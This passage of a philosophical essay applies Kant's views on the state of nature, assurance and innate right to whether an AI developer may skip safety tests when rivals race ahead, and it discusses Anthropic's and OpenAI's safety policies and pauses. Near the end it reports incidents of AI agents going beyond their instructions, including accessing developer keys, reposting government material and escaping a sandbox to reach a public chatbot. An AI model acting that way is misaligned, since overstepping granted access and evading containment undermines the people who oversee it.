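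Varden argues that legitimacy depends on a state's institutions. She also notes that Kant forbids revolution but holds that if one succeeds, people must respect the new sovereign. This helps explain how a rightful state can have an ugly history, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide how to found one.

### No wrong to each other, but wrong in the highest degree

According to Kant (6:307–308), people who choose to stay in the state of nature do one another no wrong even when they fight, because each claims a liberty to act as he sees fit and thereby allows the others the same liberty, as if they had agreed to this. But he says they do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing a condition in which nobody is secure in what is his.

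Kant explains this in a note by distinguishing what is only formally wrong from what is also materially wrong. Ripstein interprets a material wrong as a violation of a particular person's right, and the formal wrong as remaining in a condition where nobody can have rights to external things.

Kant's example of a garrison whose captors broke the terms of surrender supports a weaker claim than his general verdict. He says only that the side that broke the terms has no complaint, not that the first garrison had none. The verdict covers only people who intend to remain without law, so Bernd cannot use it to excuse a raid on Anna's field once she has offered to accept a court.

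When Kant says that people who choose lawlessness do wrong "in the highest degree", he probably means that they reject the condition under which laws could bind anyone, whereas a murderer breaks a law that continues to bind everyone. Varden similarly says that they renounce any concept of right, even if they wrong no particular individual. Kant can hardly mean that two farmers who fail to set up a court are crueller than a murderer.

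Kant defines right as a relation between persons, so it may still seem odd to count this as a violation of right. One possible answer is that everyone is a victim, since Kant says that acts like the betrayal of the garrison overthrow the rights of people generally. If so, outsiders may have grounds for complaint even though the fighters no longer do.

### Joining others or keeping away

The duty to enter a lawful condition applies only to people who cannot avoid one another. Kant draws this limit from his reading of Ulpian's second and third formulas (6:236). The third says "give each his own", which Kant thinks absurd taken literally, because nobody can give a person what he already has. He therefore reads it as a command to enter a society that makes possessions secure, addressed only to people who cannot keep apart. The second formula demands that a person wrong no one, and a hermit can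 obey it without founding a court. Anna and Bernd, who cannot avoid each other, can obey it only by founding one.

In a note to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), his essay on how states could end war, Kant explains how someone can wrong a neighbour merely by living near him in the state of nature (8:349). He accepts the common assumption that people may treat someone as an enemy only if he has actively harmed them, but only where both people live under law, because an authority with power over both then gives each of them security. In the state of nature, a neighbour takes this security away by living without law, and is a constant threat even if he does nothing. Anna may therefore require Bernd either to enter a common lawful condition with her or to leave her vicinity.

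Bernd faces the same lawlessness from Anna and can make the same demand, so she can hardly insist on it unless she is willing to enter a lawful condition herself. In the main text, Kant also lets a person treat a neighbour as an enemy only after asking him for a guarantee of peace and not receiving one. Without these limits, the note could serve as an excuse for attacking anyone nearby. Moving away is a limited solution because, as Kant points out in §43, the earth's surface is finite, and if Bernd leaves the valley he will eventually settle near somebody else.

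Kant says in the note that a lawless neighbour harms Anna, which appears to conflict with his claim in §42 that lawless parties do each other no wrong. The two passages are consistent if §42 concerns people who both want to remain without law and the note concerns someone who refuses a neighbour's request for law.

### What the duty demands before law exists

Kant's most concrete guidance on how people should behave while they still have no court is in the preliminary articles of *Toward Perpetual Peace*. He wrote them for states, but some of his reasons apply to any parties without a common judge. The sixth article forbids acts of war that would make mutual trust impossible in a later peace, such as assassination, poisoning, incitement to treason and breaking the terms of a surrender. Unless the parties keep some trust in each other's way of thinking, he argues, they can never conclude a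 peace, and the war will become one of extermination. He also expects people who use such methods in war to keep using them in peacetime. The first article rules out peace treaties that secretly reserve grounds for a future war, because such a treaty is only a truce.

Kant holds that some of these articles, including the ban on acts that destroy trust, apply immediately and in all circumstances. Others, such as the one on gradually abolishing standing armies, permit delay as long as the parties do not lose sight of the purpose or postpone compliance indefinitely. So a party might keep its weapons for a time while it works towards law, but it may not break the terms of a surrender in the meantime.

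Elisabeth Ellis develops a more general standard from Kant's idea of provisional right. *Kant's Politics* (Ellis 2005) applies the idea to existing institutions and practices that are consistent with the possibility of progress. In *Kant's Political Theory*, a collection Ellis edited, the test is whether a practice "leaves open the possibility" of progress toward freedom. For people in a state of nature, this amounts to a rule against making a future lawful condition impossible. Bernd may keep farming and defend his orchard, but he may not, for example, drive out every settler who would support a court.

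In *Political Obligations and Provisional Rights*, Messina agrees with Ellis that rights to external things always remain provisional in our world. If so, the rule never stops applying, and people who already live under governments must follow it too.

Karolis (2008), reviewing *Kant's Politics*, admires the book but doubts that it offers a new political theory rather than an adaptation of the categorical imperative. He also thinks Kant's conception of freedom is poorly suited to politics. A more serious problem for this report is that Ellis's standard may be too weak. Hardly anything short of extermination makes a lawful condition strictly impossible. If Bernd refuses a court, his grandchildren might still accept one, so he could apparently meet the standard while refusing all his life. Yet Kant commands him to enter a lawful condition, not merely to keep one possible.

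The standard is more plausible if it also forbids making a lawful condition less likely or postponing it indefinitely. Kant's remark about dates that never come supports this stronger version. But people must then judge which acts make law less likely, and they may disagree about that in good faith too.

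## The view that missing assurance releases a developer from unilateral restraint

Developer L could use Kant's rule about forbearance to justify skipping its three-month delay. The argument would go like this:

1. No enforceable rule makes both L and R finish their safety tests before releasing a model.
2. Where no enforceable rule binds two parties, neither owes the other restraint without assurance of the same restraint in return.
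3. R has given L no such assurance.
4. L's delay would be restraint of this kind.
5. So L does not owe the delay.

This view is an inference from Kant's writing about possessions. It appeals partly because L has to show only that R has not bound itself, not that R is reckless. L also claims no privilege, since R may reason the same way about L.

### Testing the premises on L and R

The example assumes that no law requires either company to wait, but real developers do face some rules on AI. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, developers' own safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So the argument can release a real developer only from steps that the law does not already require.

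The premise about reciprocal restraint is more problematic. Suppose Anna and Bernd sell apples in the same town. If Anna picks hers early and reaches the market first, Bernd loses customers, but she has taken nothing of his and needs no release from a duty to him. L is in much the same position. R might lose sales if L launches, but R never had a right that L should wait, so L has no duty to R that the missing assurance could suspend. Taken literally, Kant's rule could release L only from respecting R's property, such as its chips or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but a company that wants to launch early is seeking release from a duty to wait.

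L does better to appeal to innate equality. If R demanded that L delay its models but refused to delay its own, L could reply that R may not hold L to a rule that R rejects for itself. This reply works for any standard of care that L follows and R ignores, whether or not property is involved. But it only answers demands from R. A member of the public who asks L to finish its tests poses no comparable danger to L, so L cannot accuse her of refusing the restraint she asks of L.

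Ripstein's point about subordination also applies less directly here. Unlike a farmer whose neighbour grazes cattle on his land, L keeps control of its chips, staff and model while it waits. R gains an opportunity but does not get to use anything that belongs to L.

Real rivals usually offer each other some assurance. GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one. But companies can revise these frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so by Kant's standard they are weak assurance at best. L's own framework gives R just as little assurance, so if the argument releases L from restraint, it also releases R.

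Even if all the premises hold, they show only that L does not owe the delay *to R*. L might still owe it to customers under a contract, or to people whom a faulty model could injure.

### No complaint, permission and duty

The argument supports only the claim that R cannot complain if L races. R has lost nothing that belonged to it, and it has refused the rule that it would need to cite against L. It does not follow that L may race, or that L ought to race.

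L may race only if nobody else has a rightful objection either. When two drivers race each other through a village, the villagers can object to the speed of both, even though neither driver can object to the other's. Kant likewise condemns people who choose to live without law, although they cannot object to one another's conduct.

Even if L has no duty to wait, it may still wait, so the claim that L ought to race needs a further reason. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay in November, and that Amodei said a longer one was possible if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The six-week delay broke no rule of Kant's, and a longer one would not either.

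One possible reason that a developer ought to keep up is rightful honour. L might say that by waiting it makes itself a mere means for R. But a company that delays a model to find its faults is pursuing its own purpose, even if R profits from the delay. Rightful honour would be more relevant if L waited only because R had threatened it. The more common reason, and the one companies themselves usually give, is about results. They argue that if the careful companies stop, the careless ones will lead.

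### How Anthropic's policy treats competitors

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise made no exception for competition.

Anthropic dropped it in the February 2026 rewrite. The version that took effect on July 8 separates the steps Anthropic expects to take regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

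Anthropic does commit to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that mark a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. Its commitment is weaker when a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, though not necessarily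 by delaying.

If L had adopted this policy, neither commitment to delay would apply to it, because R is too close behind for L to have a clear lead and R has given no evidence that its model is safe. The policy therefore requires the least of a developer when competitive pressure is strongest.

L would still have some obligations under the policy. Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whatever its rivals do, and to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk from all developers' models. It also promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against people seeking help to make chemical or biological weapons. After readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. The current text goes a little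 further, saying that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. This is a stated intention that leaves the decision with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's clause and the view at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it handles severe risks. OpenAI writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

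Otherwise, the framework's requirements do not depend on what rivals do. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For a "Critical" model, which could open up unprecedented routes to such harm, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation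 before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that it was working on a framework to codify this.

OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite defaults. Under the 2025 clause, OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival releases something dangerous. Anthropic commits to the industry-wide standard only when it is well ahead or has evidence that its rivals are careful. Kant's rule is closer to Anthropic's default, because he says nobody has to wait for a loss before asking for a guarantee. OpenAI's clause resembles the wait-and-see strategy that Ripstein contrasts with Kant's argument.

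Semafor reported similar worries about acting alone from the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, who had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Nobody owes what they cannot do, so L would not owe the delay if it were impossible. But L plainly can hold back a model for three months, though it may lose its lead by doing so, and Kant does not treat losses from respecting a right as a reason to ignore it.

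### Consequences and reciprocity

The companies' main argument is about consequences. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's condition about the overall risk of severe harm also concerns consequences. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, came closer to an argument from reciprocity when he told *Time*, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The official policy suggests he meant that such commitments would be futile, though he could have meant that they would be unfair to Anthropic.

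Kant's argument differs from the consequence argument because it concerns what L and R can demand of each other. It would work equally well if L's delay made the world safer, or if R were the more careful of the two, so a reckless company could use it as easily as a responsible one. The consequence argument supports only a developer that is more careful than its rivals, though most developers probably believe they are.

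To use the consequence argument, L would have to show that R will not slow down in response to the delay, that R's leading would be worse than L's leading, and that this difference outweighs the danger of releasing a model before its tests are finished. The last is especially hard because L does not yet know whether its model has a serious fault. L's lead also has mixed effects on safety. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others more forcefully towards better practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also says, without attaching any condition about rivals, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

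The two arguments differ most when one company is far ahead. Suppose L leads R by two years. On the consequence argument, L should use some of that time for testing, as Anthropic promises to do, because R cannot overtake it in three months. Kant's rule releases a strong party, like the man with guard dogs, from restraint as readily as a weak one. A secure leader therefore has to show more restraint under the consequence argument than under Kant's rule.

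The consequence argument can also justify more than Kant would accept. If L's launch would wrong the people it endangers, the good L will do with its lead cannot make the launch rightful. Kant rejected the settlers' appeal to the spread of civilisation for the same reason. The argument may give L a good reason to launch if L already has a right to, but on Kant's account it cannot create that right.

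A further difficulty arises when each company considers only the risk that its own model adds. Suppose six developers each release a risky model. Each might correctly find that its model adds little to the danger, because five others are already available. All six would then go ahead, although together they would create a risk that none of them would have accepted alone. Anthropic's promise to admit high absolute risk makes this problem visible but does not stop the releases.

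Anthropic's policy is much closer to Kant where it discusses how well developers should guard their model weights. Anthropic says there that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats, and Kant thinks much the same of neighbours under a common authority.

### Criticism and replies

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's rewrite concerns broken promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if it would be dangerous, and asks how far this amounts to breaking promises. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, defends the change. He thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals work better. A board member quoted by Semafor similarly preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

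This defence explains why Anthropic might regret the old pledge, but regretting a promise does not release anyone from it. Anthropic may not have been bound as a matter of right, however. For Kant, a contract requires one party to promise and another to accept (§19), and it is doubtful that anyone accepted the 2023 policy in this sense, particularly as Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document. Employees who turned down other jobs because of the pledge would have a better complaint than the general public, though it might still be a complaint about honesty that no court could enforce.

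Dropping the pledge also has a drawback that Karnofsky's defence does not remove. If a developer gives up an unconditional promise when competition intensifies, its rivals have less reason to trust its next promise. Revising a policy openly is nothing like the treachery that Kant forbids in war, but rivals can now cite Anthropic's decision to justify their own haste.

OpenAI's clause drew objections as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported on the criticism and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. One worry is that the least careful company could lower everyone's standards. If R released a model with almost no testing, L could cut its own tests from three months to one and still be more protective than R. A third company could then cite L to justify its own cuts. OpenAI's four conditions partly address this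 worry. The requirement not to increase overall risk would block the worst of these cuts, and public acknowledgement would let outsiders object. But OpenAI judges whether it has met the conditions, and a rival with the same clause would also judge its own case.

Critics can also attack the assumption that a careful leader makes AI safe enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to Amodei's latest essay, Mowshowitz (2026) complains about the claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, saying that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If that claim is wrong, a careful company may gain little for the world by staying ahead. This criticism does not affect Kant's reciprocity argument, which does not depend on L's ability to build AI safely, but for the same reason the argument cannot reassure anyone who is worried about the outcome.

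### The condition attached to the release

Kant ties the release from restraint to the duty to enter a lawful condition, so L may cite the lack of assurance from R only while L is ready to accept a rule that binds them both. If R proposes an enforceable testing standard and L lobbies to defeat it, L has helped to cause the insecurity it uses as an excuse, just as Bernd does when he refuses Anna's court.

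The companies have taken some steps towards meeting this condition. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, arguing that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so L would still have no assurance even if R agreed to such a proposal.

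Anthropic's policy contains a rule that resembles Kant's condition. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers are creating anyway, it must report what it has done to raise public awareness of the danger and to encourage appropriate regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. But a company could satisfy the reporting rule by describing a modest lobbying effort. Kant's condition is stricter because it requires L to submit to a common rule, even one tougher than L would have written.

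## The view that restraint is owed to the public whatever rivals do

R's refusal to promise anything limits what R can demand of L, but it doesn't obviously affect what L owes a nurse who has never heard of either company and whose hospital a faulty model might shut down. If L owes her careful testing, it seems to owe it however R behaves. Kant's remarks on innate right, necessity, and following the moral law when others break it support this conclusion, but the simplest argument for it comes from the terms of his rule about assurance.

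### What bystanders have not refused

Kant's release from restraint applies only against someone who asks for restraint and refuses it in return. The nurse does not refuse L restraint, since she has no model that could endanger L and already stays out of its data centres and leaves its bank accounts alone, as the law requires. L therefore cannot use R's refusal to justify denying her restraint.

Debts work the same way. Suppose Anna owes Bernd ten coins, and a third settler, Clara, owes Anna ten. If Clara refuses to pay, Anna may find it harder to pay Bernd, but she still owes him, and only Bernd can release her from the debt. R's haste can make it harder for L to be careful, but it cannot cancel a duty L owes to others.

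L might reply that many members of the public are hardly bystanders, since they use AI every day, own shares in the companies and want new models soon. But their consent cannot cover anyone else, and it covers only what they knew about. Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that a person can assent to how someone treats her only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. It is not enough that she would have welcomed the result. If a thief takes an object that his victim meant to give him, she still has not agreed to the theft. Most people could not know that L had skipped its tests, and could not stop the launch even if they knew.

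Korsgaard uses this condition to explain what is wrong with coercion and deception, which succeed only because the victim lacks power or knowledge. If L openly launched a half-tested model, the launch would not depend on anyone's ignorance, so the objection would have to be that it was dangerous. If L let customers believe that the tests were complete, it would also be deceiving them and so, on Korsgaard's account, treating them as mere means.

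### Bodies, data and innate right

The argument about bystanders depends on the premise that the public has not refused L anything. An argument from innate right does not need this premise. On the better-supported reading of Kant, missing assurance suspends only duties about possessions. If that reading is right, missing assurance cannot release L from its duty not to kill or injure people, including R's engineers.

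Innate right applies directly when a model disables the machines keeping the nurse's patients alive. It applies less directly when a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, because the terrorist does the killing and L's wrong, if there is one, is having equipped him. It doesn't cover an emptied bank account or a stolen file, because people acquire their rights to money and files.

The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September concerned data and computer systems. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company's AI agents had found developer keys giving access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only information that was already public. Other agents went beyond their instructions by taking freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere on the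 internet. None of this seems to have injured anyone, so the argument from innate right applies better to the disasters people fear than to the incidents so far. For intrusions of this kind, L's critics have to rely on the point that the victims never refused L anything.

In *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, Williams (2018) draws on another part of Korsgaard's work to conclude that even innate rights are imperfect until a public authority makes them consistent, because people who defend themselves in good faith may end up fighting one another. But L has no reason to think the nurse is attacking it.

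### Why necessity gives L no right

Kant denies that there is a "right of necessity", meaning a right to save your own life by killing someone who has done nothing to threaten you (6:235–236). He distinguishes this from self-defence, where a person may kill a wrongful attacker and any advice to show moderation belongs to ethics rather than to right. In Kant's example, a shipwrecked sailor pushes another man off a plank to save himself, though that man has used no violence against anyone. Kant thinks a right to do this would make the doctrine of right contradict itself, presumably because one man would have a right to his life and the other a right to take it.

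L's position is weaker than the sailor's because it stands to lose its lead, and at worst its business, but not its life. Kant spares the sailor punishment only because no threatened penalty could outweigh certain drowning. A large enough fine could outweigh the profit from launching three months early, so a developer that injured people under competitive pressure could not even claim the sailor's immunity.

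L might answer that it wants to save the public from R rather than save itself. In this passage, Kant does not discuss killing one innocent person to save others. But if necessity creates no right because the victim keeps her own right, it is hard to see why it matters who benefits from her death.

### Following the moral law when others break it

In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagines a "kingdom of ends", a community whose members all make laws for one another and treat one another as ends. He does not think it exists, and he admits that someone who acts as a member of it cannot count on others to do the same, or on nature to reward him (4:438–439). Even so, the command to act this way "remains in full force, because it commands categorically", in the translation Korsgaard uses.

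This passage rules out the most general version of L's excuse, which is that a rule binds no one while others ignore it. But the claim is about ethics, which nobody may enforce as such. It also does not settle what the moral law requires of L, which L has to work out by testing the principle on which it would act.

On Korsgaard's interpretation, a principle fails the test of universal law if everyone's acting on it would defeat its purpose. The principle of making false promises to get cash fails because, if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises. Suppose L's principle is to skip tests to get ahead. If every developer did so, skipping tests would put nobody ahead, so the principle fails.

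But suppose L skips tests only to avoid falling behind. If every developer did the same, none would fall behind, so each would achieve its purpose. L probably still could not *will* a world in which every company ships half-tested models, because its own staff would have to live there. In Kant's system, though, a principle that fails only because it cannot be willed as a universal law violates an imperfect duty, which sets an end without fixing how much anyone must do for it. This application to AI is an inference from Kant and Korsgaard, but if it is correct, the categorical imperative condemns racing for the lead more clearly than racing to keep up, which is how both L and R would presumably describe what they are doing.

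### How much risk L may impose

Pushing a shipwrecked man off his plank kills him, but launching an AI system that may have a hidden fault might harm nobody. People also impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive a car or light a stove. If innate right forbade all such risks, it would forbid most everyday activities. Kant's universal principle of right must therefore permit some of them, presumably those that everyone could impose on everyone else while all remained free.

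Driving at a moderate speed plausibly passes, since drivers endanger one another to a similar degree and all of them get to drive. L's case is more one-sided, because L can endanger the nurse with its model and she can do nothing comparable to L. That is a reason to hold L to a stricter limit than drivers, but it does not determine what the limit is.

So the difference between risk and assault weakens the comparison with the shipwreck much more than it weakens the argument about bystanders. Someone who makes the argument about bystanders can accept that L may impose some risk, and need only deny that the permissible amount rises when R becomes careless.

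People disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz regards even Anthropic's idea of best practice as "woefully inadequate". Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. OpenAI has conceded that it will be difficult to make safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Kant expects sincere people to disagree about such things until they have a public standard.

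L does not need to know exactly how much risk is acceptable, however, to see that R has not changed the amount. L planned three months of tests because it thought they might find a serious fault, and R's being close to launching does not make a fault less likely. If L then drops the tests, it does so because of the race, since it has learned nothing new about its model. L could appeal more plausibly to the vagueness of "acceptable risk" if it had sincerely concluded, before it heard about R, that two months were enough.

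### When waiting exposes the public to R

The argument about consequences is more troubling here because the people L might endanger by launching are the same people R might endanger if L waits. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if the careful company builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% if a rival does. The commenter concludes that stopping alone would then be a bad bet.

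These figures are for a company that stops altogether, but L is considering waiting only three months. Suppose that finishing the tests would raise L's own chance of a good outcome from 80% to 84%, and that waiting gives R a probability *q* of taking the lead, in which case the chance falls to 60%. If L waits, the overall chance is 0.84(1 − *q*) + 0.60*q*, which exceeds 0.80 whenever *q* is less than one in six. These numbers are illustrative, and L would have an incentive to exaggerate *q*. But a company could accept all the commenter's premises and still have good reason to wait.

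A Kantian could also object to adding up the dangers in this way, because a duty not to injure people is different from a duty to minimise the total injuries that all companies cause. If L waits and R's model then kills people, R has wronged them, whereas L wrongs them if it launches and its own model kills them. L may well have some duty to protect the public from R, but it would be a duty to help, and such duties usually leave more latitude about how to fulfil them. They are unlikely to require L to endanger the people it is protecting.

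Many readers find this attitude too easy on L, because it seems to let L avoid doing wrong itself while somebody worse takes over. Korsgaard takes this complaint seriously, and begins her article with the worry that Kant leaves good people powerless against evil.

### Korsgaard on lying to a murderer

Her example is Kant's notorious claim that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks at the door whether his intended victim is at home. Kant adds that a liar may have to answer for what follows. If the victim has slipped out unnoticed and the lie leads the murderer to him, the liar shares the blame for his death.

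Korsgaard thinks that Kant's test of universal law permits this lie. The murderer hides his purpose, so he assumes that the person at the door does not know what he wants. He would therefore believe the answer even if everybody lied to murderers. By deceiving others he has put himself "in a morally unprotected position". But she thinks the lie violates Kant's command to treat humanity as an end, because nobody can assent to being deceived. She concludes that morality sometimes allows, or even requires, an act that is wrong from an ideal point of view, and that Kantians need special principles for dealing with evil.

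*Kantian Maxims and Lying* describes the resulting two-level theory, in which the test of universal law always applies, but the commands based on humanity and the kingdom of ends may give way in some dealings with evil people. *Lying, Deception and Kant* states the exception more narrowly, limiting it to defending oneself or another person against evil. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* rejects Korsgaard's starting point and argues that the test of universal law also forbids the lie. If so, the two levels agree about the lie, whereas her argument needs them to differ.

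Even if Korsgaard is right, her exception is of little use to L, because it concerns what a person may do *to the wrongdoer*. If R hides its plans to trick L, perhaps L may mislead R about L's own plans. But the nurse has deceived nobody, and in Korsgaard's example she corresponds to the intended victim. Korsgaard's argument would not support a householder who protected his friend by setting fire to a neighbour's house. R is also not much like the murderer, since it may be careless or may sincerely believe that its tests are good enough, and neither is an evil purpose.

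### Schapiro on subverted rules

Tamar Schapiro offers a different explanation in "Compliance, Complicity, and the Nature of Nonideal Conditions" (2003). According to Williams, she sees moral rules as ways of taking part in decent relations with others. Honesty matters because it lets people deal with one another in good faith. When somebody uses an honest answer to commit murder, the person who gave it follows the letter of the rule but betrays its spirit.

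Schapiro distinguishes this kind of subversion from ordinary transgression, and Williams illustrates the difference with friendship. A friend who is neglectful, or even occasionally disloyal, is still a friend, and one can reproach him or let the matter pass. If he has betrayed the friendship entirely, continuing to treat him as a friend has a different meaning, and may make a person complicit in her own exploitation. Schapiro thinks the person's conduct is still constrained in such a case. She should look for a "surrogate" action that honours the original ideal as well as circumstances allow, and she has reason to regret what she gives up. The lie at the door, for example, still honours the more minimal ideal of protecting people's lives.

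Applying this to developers is again an inference, but it helps separate two kinds of restraint. Suppose L and R have agreed to share their safety research, and R joined only to copy L's work while racing ahead in secret. R has subverted the agreement, and L would be helping R exploit it if it kept sending its results. L could stop, and perhaps publish the most important findings for everyone as a surrogate. If R only tested less than L does, it would be acting more like the neglectful friend.

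L's safety tests are meant to find faults in L's model before they hurt someone. They still serve that purpose after R's betrayal, even when the agreement has lost its point. The exception is a safeguard that works only if every developer has it. If R's model already gives anyone instructions for a certain weapon, L protects few people by withholding the same instructions. Schapiro's argument might then allow L to put its effort elsewhere. But it would not justify launching a model that might break into hospitals by itself, because R's release does not make that harm less serious.

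Williams goes further than Schapiro and argues that badly arranged institutions can leave people without any innocent choice. His main example is climate change. People who drive, fly or use electricity take part in a grave injustice, though each makes no discernible difference to the outcome and can hardly avoid doing so. He does not regard them as guilty in the usual sense, and he warns that talk of complicity becomes hand-wringing unless people are willing to change things.

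A developer could try to describe itself this way, as one participant in a race that nobody controls. This seems partly fair, since L cannot end the race by leaving it. But L is one of only a handful of companies, and a single faulty model could do great harm. L can also hold that model back, whereas a commuter often has no other way to get to work.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Developers have held back several times this year while their rivals had given no enforceable assurance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company paused because of a cyberattack on the startup Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's systems, and because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. It wanted time to harden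 its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. OpenAI had already carried out its pause by then, so it had not made the pause conditional on Anthropic doing the same.

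OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions. While working on a search task with a stored copy of the web, the agent found a gap that let it reach a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system itself to look for further weaknesses. The incident happened on September 20, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed 11 days later, on October 1. The wider pause may have been shorter, since Condon dates that decision to just after a disclosure on September 25. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI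 risk* listed containing models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, as the safeguard for the research stage.

A third decision by OpenAI is the closest to L's, since the company already had a new model and held it back because of how it behaved. On September 28 it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI needed to weigh that persistence against the model's unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

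Of these steps, only Anthropic's delay of pretraining did not follow an incident or a problem with a particular model. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. A third replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a pretence.

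Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would take about two weeks longer to fully automate AI research and about four weeks longer to automate nearly all white-collar work.

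These estimates of how much later dangerous capabilities arrive don't measure how much safer Anthropic's next model will be. The company might use six weeks to make its model much harder to steal even if the industry barely slowed down. For L, too, the relevant benefit of waiting is that its tests may find a fault, whatever the general pace of AI.

The pauses make it hard for L to claim that a company in a close race cannot wait. They are weaker evidence that it could wait three months, because OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks and left some work running. OpenAI's pauses also followed failures that threatened OpenAI itself, so self-interest may explain much of its caution. Anthropic chose its delay in advance, but had not completed it by early December.

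OpenAI and Anthropic explained these delays by reference to their own standards. A company may hold itself to a standard that nobody has a right to demand, so these explanations leave open whether either company *owed* the public the delays. The answer affects who may challenge a company's decision to resume. In September OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. If the people its models might injure had a right to those safeguards, they also had grounds to contest that decision.

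## The view that the main duty becomes building enforceable rules

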